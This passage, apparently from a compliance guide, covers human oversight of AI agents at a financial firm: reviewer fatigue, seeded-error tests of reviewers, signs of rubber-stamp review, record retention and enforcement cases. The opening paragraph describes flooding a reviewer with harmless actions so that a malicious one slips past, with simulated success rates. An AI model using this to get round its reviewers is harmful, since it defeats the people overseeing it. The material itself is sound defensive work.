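If the reviewer sees too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead unread, but if the reviewer sees too many, harmless ones use up the attention that the dangerous ones need. An attacker could exploit this limited attention. In another simulation, with C at 25, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster might try this on the example firm by sending dozens of ordinary requests before the fraudulent one.

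Turan assumed the formula for reviewer fatigue rather than measuring how real people tire, and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The formula is also severe, because the reviewer never recovers during a break and eventually misses four in five dangerous actions. If reviewers tired less, reviewing every action could be the safest choice. The risk scores, by contrast, came from running the rules and the model on the 125 actions, although Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous.

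Turan also had an AI model rate those actions under three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

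The example firm can run the same test on its own triggers with real employees. For two people, kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two principals read the same 100 old replies, each mark ten as recommending a product, and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, since both leave most replies unmarked, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. They should discuss the ten replies on which they differed and rewrite the trigger.

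Disagreement of this kind matters less for wires, because the customer's request usually settles what the amount should be. Turan likewise limits the argument to judgements without an objective answer and excludes cases such as banking fraud. Fatigue could still affect someone who checks wires, but 15 a day is not many. Even in Turan's model with C at 10, the reviewer would be 90% reliable on the 15th wire, while someone reading 400 replies would be 20% reliable for most of the day.

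### Whether fewer approvals weaken oversight

A critic could fairly object that each approval the firm removes is one less chance to catch a mistake. Triggers cover only the dangers someone thought of, and a person who reads everything may notice others. A firm that wants to save money also has a reason to call more and more of its work routine.

The effect of removing approvals depends on what they were achieving. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is already more autonomous than the firm's policy specifies. Removing them makes the policy match what already happens and gives the reviewer time for other work.

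Suppose the reply agent makes eight mistakes a day, and the two serious ones are in the 30 replies that hit a trigger. One associate who reads all 400 replies has 54 seconds for each and catches perhaps 20% of the mistakes. If the associate reads only the triggered replies and a sample, they might catch 60% of the mistakes in the triggered replies and 40% of those in the sample.

| Mistakes caught per day | Reads all 400 replies | Uses triggers and a sample |
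|---|---|---|
| Serious (2 made) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Minor (6 made) | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.44 |

The associate catches fewer mistakes in total, as the critic says, but three times as many of the serious ones. That is a good trade if the firm has sorted its replies well. If one of the serious mistakes were in a reply that hit no trigger, most of the gain would disappear. These catch rates are assumptions, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether people catch more when they have more time. A firm that can afford four reviewers might do better to have them read everything.

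Some evidence suggests that people who approve fewer actions can still pay attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Those users could step in while the agents worked, though. The associate who samples yesterday's replies reads them too late to interrupt, so sampling is a weaker form of oversight.

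The firm can reduce the risk of treating too much work as routine by controlling who may change the list of triggers. The head of operations owns the agent and gains from faster replies, so the head of compliance should decide whether to remove any approval requirement. She should ask for at least 300 sampled replies of that kind and an estimate of how many errors the associate misses. Adding a requirement should be much easier. If the associate finds two similar errors in a week, a person should have to approve all replies of that kind until the analyst has fixed the cause and the senior associate has tested the fix.

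## Testing the reviewers and keeping evidence

The example firm cannot tell from its ordinary records how many mistakes the junior associate misses, because those records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. To find out, the firm can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue and count how many the associate catches.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or misses it, the software shows that the threat was fictional and records the result. Managers get a score for each screener and each type of threat without using real weapons.

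A test can also make reviewers look better than they are if it contains many more errors than their usual work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If the example firm filled an afternoon's queue with errors, the associate would probably catch a larger share of them than on an ordinary day.

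Airports also face covert tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew the system's weaknesses better than most smugglers would, so the result doesn't measure how often checkpoints miss ordinary threats. But their tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, while a projected image tests only the person at the screen.

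The example firm can run both kinds of test. It can seed errors to measure how well the reviewer catches them. For the covert test, an outsider could pose as a customer and email a request to change bank details, to see whether an employee calls the number on file.

### Choosing realistic errors

The best seeded errors resemble ones the agent has already made. The firm can collect past errors from failed release tests, the associate's past rejections and customers' complaints, then put similar ones into new replies. Invented errors tend to be too obvious. An agent rarely misspells a customer's name, but it may well quote the correct fee for the wrong service.

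Industry alerts can suggest errors that the firm has not seen yet. In a National Law Review alert, a law firm asks what happens when AI answers a customer's email containing a complaint that the employee has no authority to handle alone. The example firm could seed a friendly reply that covers statement dates but ignores the customer's complaint, two paragraphs down, that someone had traded without permission.

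The head of compliance can run the test for replies, because she is outside operations. The analyst can suggest types of error but should not know which ones she uses. The head of operations should not choose them, because a high score would help to justify fewer approvals. The firm needs someone else, perhaps an outside consultant, to run the test for wires. The head of compliance checks large wires and stands in for the finance manager, so she would be testing a control she is part of.

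She should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when. She should also promise that the firm will use the scores to improve the review, not to punish people. A reviewer who fears a penalty can protect their score by rejecting anything slightly unusual.

### Keeping seeded errors away from customers

The associate will miss some seeded errors, so the firm has to assume that the associate will approve any of them. It can protect customers in four steps:

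1. The head of compliance creates several fictional customers in the database, with realistic histories and with email addresses and phone numbers that reach her.
2. The IT manager sets the mail server to hold every message to those addresses, and tests the block with a harmless reply.
3. She adds the seeded replies to the queue at irregular times.
4. Once the associate has decided on a reply, the software reveals the test and explains the error.

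The test customers should be fictional because a careful reviewer may phone the customer before deciding. If the firm had altered a reply to a real customer, the call would confuse that customer. The firm should also label the messages as tests in its records, so nobody later counts a fictional complaint as a real one.

Seeding errors in wires is riskier, because a mistake in the test could move money. The firm could give the finance manager 30 old requests and altered instructions in the bank's practice system. That measures whether she can spot an error when she knows she is being tested, but not whether she does so late on the last day of the quarter. A more realistic test would put an incorrect wire in her normal queue, set up to send the firm's own money to another account it owns. At one wire a week, collecting 50 results would take almost a year.

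### What 31 out of 50 means

Suppose the head of compliance plants two errors a day among the 67 replies the associate reads. After 25 working days she has planted 50 errors and the associate has caught 31, a catch rate of 62%.

Another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. If p is the share caught, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96, a 95% interval for the true catch rate is:

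(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 31 out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 74%. If the firm repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

| Errors seeded | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 31 | 48% to 74% |
| 200 | 124 | 55% to 68% |

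With ten errors, the firm could not tell a reviewer who catches a third of mistakes from one who catches four-fifths. Even 50 errors leave a lot of doubt. If the associate caught 35 of 50 the next time, the new interval would be 56% to 81%, which overlaps the old one so much that the head of operations could not fairly claim an improvement. The firm needs about four times as many errors to halve the width of an interval.

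The formula treats the seeded errors as a random sample of the agent's real mistakes, which they never quite are. It also doesn't measure how often the associate rejects correct replies. Suppose that in the same five weeks the associate wrongly rejected 32 of about 1,600 correct replies, or 2%. The firm needs that figure too, because a later rise in the catch rate might only mean that the associate had begun to reject more replies, whether right or wrong.

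The firm can use the catch rate to estimate how many real mistakes the associate missed. If the associate caught 40 during the test, the replies they read probably contained about 40 ÷ 0.62, or 65, so they missed about 25. The ends of the catch rate's interval give totals of 54 and 83. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar calculation for software faults in the early 1970s. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the real ones are harder, the firm will underestimate how many the associate missed.

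### When reviewers always miss one type

The head of compliance had used five types of error, with ten of each.

| Type of error | Caught, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that belongs to a different service | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Answer to the wrong question | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| Complaint treated as a routine question | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| Product recommendation in a routine reply | 7 | 40% to 89% |
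| Missing condition | 0 | 0% to 28% |

Ten errors are too few to rank the first four types, but enough to show that the associate rarely, if ever, notices a missing condition. One reply with a missing condition told a customer that the firm waives its transfer fee, but left out the minimum balance the customer must hold.

The overall figure of 62% depends on the test using equal numbers of each type of error. The associate caught 31 of the other 40 errors, or 77.5%. If half of the agent's real mistakes were missing conditions, the true catch rate would be about 39%. If only one in 20 were, it would be about 74%. So the firm should weight each type's score by its best estimate of how often the agent makes that mistake.

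Before changing anything, the head of compliance should find out why the associate missed all ten. If the review screen shows the customer's message but not the fee rules, more careful reading wouldn't have helped, and the firm should put the relevant rule beside the draft. If the associate can see the rule but doesn't think to check the draft against it, a question on the screen such as "Does this fee have a condition?" may be enough. If the associate doesn't understand the rules, they need training, or someone who understands the rules should read those replies.

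The firm could also have software insert the full fee paragraph, including the conditions, whenever a reply mentions the fee, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch omissions. A second reader with the same screen and training would probably miss the same ten.

After the change, the head of compliance should seed ten new missing conditions, because the associate will remember the old ones. If the associate catches eight, the interval of 49% to 94% lies well above the earlier one, so the firm can be fairly confident that the change worked.

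### Signs of empty review

Between tests, the firm can look for signs in its ordinary records that reviewers approve work without checking it. Each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves nearly everything | The agent is good | Seed errors |
| Reviews take a few seconds | The replies are short and use standard wording | Compare the times with the length of each reply |
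| The reviewer approves 40 items in one minute | They read each one earlier and clicked at the end | Check when they opened each item |
| There are no written reasons | The form doesn't ask for any, and a correct reply needs little comment | Read the reasons for rejections |
| Customers find errors later | Every reviewer misses some | Compare the number with the measured catch rate |

Review times are useful mainly for identifying reviewers who don't read what they approve. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes about 38 seconds to read, before the reviewer looks at anything else. A reviewer who approves such replies in five seconds isn't reading them in full. A three-minute review doesn't prove that the reviewer read the reply, though, because they may have just left the screen open.

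The number of errors customers report is only a minimum. If two customers a month complain about a wrong fee, others may have paid it without noticing.

An approval rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, and it means very little alone. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject, the approval rate is:

1 − e × c − (1 − e) × f

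Three reviewers who each approve 99% of 400 replies could be doing very different work:

| Reviewer | Share of replies that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrong replies approved, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Catches a few | 5% | 20% | 16 |
| Rejects one reply in 100 at random | 5% | 1% | About 20 |

A manager who sees only the 99% cannot tell which of these reviewers the firm has. A target such as "reject at least 3%" would make matters worse, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting good replies.

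### What to record about each review

A record of a review should let someone who was not there see what the reviewer knew at the time. The law firm Cooley advises firms to describe what human review requires in practice, since reading an output is not the same as reviewing it. The record should therefore include the reviewer's checks as well as the decision.

| Item | Example | What the firm could not establish without it |
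|---|---|---|
| Version | Reply agent, release 7, with the model's name and the date of the fee list | Whether a later release fixed the fault |
| Output as the reviewer saw it | The full draft, with any warnings on the screen | Whether the error was visible |
| Evidence consulted | Customer's message and fee list, both opened | Whether the reviewer compared the draft with anything |
| Decision | Rejected | Whether the reply should have gone out |
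| Reason | "Quotes the wire fee for an account transfer" | Whether the reviewer found the real fault |
| Time | Opened at 10:41, decided at 10:44 | Whether there was time to read it |
| Reviewer's identity | Junior associate's own login | Who did the work, and whether they were independent of the maker |

The firm must save the draft itself, because the agent may write something different if asked again. If the associate edits a draft before approving it, the record should contain both versions. Otherwise it will look as though the agent got the reply right and the associate changed nothing.

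According to Sheppard Mullin, FINRA has warned that when an agent takes several steps, its actions can be difficult to trace or reconstruct, which complicates supervision and testing. For a wire transfer, the firm should therefore save the request and the records the agent used, as well as the finished instruction.

The software should create most of this record automatically, because reviewers who have to fill in seven fields for each of 67 replies will soon paste the same text into all of them. Written reasons would stay useful if the software asked for them only when a reviewer rejects or changes a draft, and for a few approvals chosen at random.

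### How long a broker-dealer must keep the records

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 and FINRA's own rules set minimum periods, which depend on the type of record.

| Record | Main rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Business communications, including replies to customers | SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) and FINRA Rule 3110.09 | Three years |
| Retail communications, with the approving principal's name and the date of approval | FINRA Rule 2210(b)(4) | Three years |
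| The daily record of money received and paid out, which includes wires | SEC Rule 17a-4(a) | Six years |
| Written supervisory procedures | SEC Rule 17a-4(e)(7) | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Records that a FINRA rule requires without giving a period | FINRA Rule 4511(b) | Six years |

The firm must keep communications and payment records for at least three years, and they must be easily accessible for the first two. It must therefore keep a reply sent on 1 December 2026 until at least 1 December 2029. FINRA is reviewing its rulebook, so the firm should check these periods against the current text before copying them into its procedures.

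None of these rules mentions seeded errors. *Control 2.12* advises firms to keep evidence of supervisory testing for at least three years. Six years would be safer, because the test results support a report that FINRA requires, and Rule 4511 may apply to those results. The files are small, so storing them for three more years would cost almost nothing.

According to FINRA, Rule 17a-4 also requires a firm either to store electronic records so that nobody can rewrite or erase them, or to keep an audit trail that meets the rule's standards. An ordinary table on a low-code platform may meet neither requirement if the IT manager can change an entry without leaving a trace. The firm should copy review records to a compliant archive every day, and copy test results there before Copilot Studio deletes them.

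### Fitting the tests into the annual review

Seeded errors can form part of the yearly test and report that Rule 3120 requires. The head of compliance could plant 50 errors in the spring, improve the review of the error type with the lowest score, and plant another 50 in the autumn. Her report would give the scores for each type with their intervals, the false rejections, what the firm changed and the result of the retest.

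*Control 2.12* includes a checklist for this annual test. It covers whether staff follow the procedures, whether the review queue and the escalation steps work, whether reviews happen on time, whether the firm meets its sampling rates and whether supervisors hold the right registrations. All six are worth checking, but a firm could pass every one with a reviewer who had caught no errors all year, because the checklist doesn't test whether reviewers notice errors.

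FINRA's suggestions have a similar gap. *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) quotes FINRA's advice that firms test generative AI for accuracy and reliability and keep monitoring its outputs. That advice doesn't cover testing the person relied on to catch the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of the seeded test.

No FINRA rule sets a passing catch rate. The firm should choose one for each type of error before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to accept whatever the associate scored. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the associate falls short. For missing conditions, it might require the associate to catch eight out of ten, and have a principal approve every reply about fees until the associate reaches that level.

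### What examiners ask about AI oversight

Public information about examinations in 2026 consists mostly of announced priorities and lawyers' comments on them. It is a more reliable guide to the subjects examiners care about than to the exact questions they ask.

For fiscal 2026, the SEC's examiners planned to evaluate whether firms had adequate procedures to monitor or supervise AI in areas including trading, fraud detection and back-office work, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The example firm's wire agent does back-office work. Corporate Compliance Insights, writing about the same priorities, warns that well-drafted documents offer no protection if firms largely fail to put them into practice.

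Examiners will assess whether a firm's operations and controls match what it has told investors about its use of AI, National Law Review reports. This point is in the priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 23 October 2026, and was carried over from the previous year. If the example firm's website promises that an employee checks every reply, its sampling plan would show that the promise is false.

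Randich said in October that FINRA wants the people accountable for AI at each firm to be "looking at the results", according to IT Brew. IOSCO's toolkit has securities regulators consider whether a person will detect and resolve a problem before it causes harm, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. A firm can measure detection directly with a catch rate, and resolution with the time between a mistake and its correction.

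In 2023, the SEC reportedly examined a group of private fund advisers that used AI. Mondaq's *The US Securities & Exchange Commission Targets AI On Multiple Fronts* lists what examiners wanted, including written supervisory procedures, internal reports of AI incidents and the names of those who develop, operate or supervise the software. An examiner could use those names to quickly check whether one person was listed as both developer and supervisor. StratiFi's *The AI Governance Questions SEC Examiners Are Asking RIAs Right Now* claims that examiners now also ask investment advisers for evidence that a person reviewed AI output before a client saw it. StratiFi is a vendor, so this is weak evidence, but it would be an obvious request.

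A firm should be able to produce its records quickly. National Law Review's *The SEC's New Exam Handbook* reports that, under the SEC's October 2026 examination handbook for investment advisers, most records are expected to be available within 24 hours, although staff usually allow two weeks for the first request. The SEC also plans to use more AI in its own examinations. Proskauer's *A "Super Intelligent" SEC Examination?* (2026) expects such tools to help examiners find patterns across large sets of documents. For example, software could easily find that a reviewer approved 40 replies in one minute every Friday, which an examiner reading by hand might never notice.

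On 4 November the OCC gave its bank examiners a more detailed framework for generative and agentic AI. It covers a system's purpose and risks and the bank's control, oversight, resilience and assurance. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework does not apply to the example firm.

### Enforcement when review exists only on paper

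Regulators have punished firms whose records or procedures described a review that people did not really carry out, though the clearest cases predate AI agents.

In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood Financial, an online broker-dealer, $57 million for a range of failures, which Robinhood neither admitted nor denied. One of the failures FINRA found was that Robinhood relied largely on software it called "option account approval bots" to approve customers for options trading, with only limited oversight by its principals. The bots approved some customers who were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience of trading options. A principal who read those applications would probably have questioned them. The fine covered much more than this, so it doesn't show what weak review alone would cost.

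In 2024, the SEC found that the files of BF Borgers, an audit firm, recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals by a second reviewer that nobody had given. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants.

An associate who opens every draft but approves it unread falls between these cases. The associate has not invented a review, and the login and time in the record are genuine. But FINRA does not count merely opening a communication as sufficient review, so the firm would still have failed to supervise its correspondence.

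A firm can't fill the gap by asking staff to vouch for themselves either. In a risk alert of 14 September 2026, SEC staff criticised investment advisers that had offered training or annual staff attestations in place of a required compliance review, according to Mondaq's *Showing Your Work*. The alert concerns a rule for advisers and is not an enforcement case. But a broker-dealer would have the same weakness if it had the junior associate sign a yearly statement that "I reviewed all replies assigned to me", because an examiner couldn't tell from the statement whether the associate had noticed anything.
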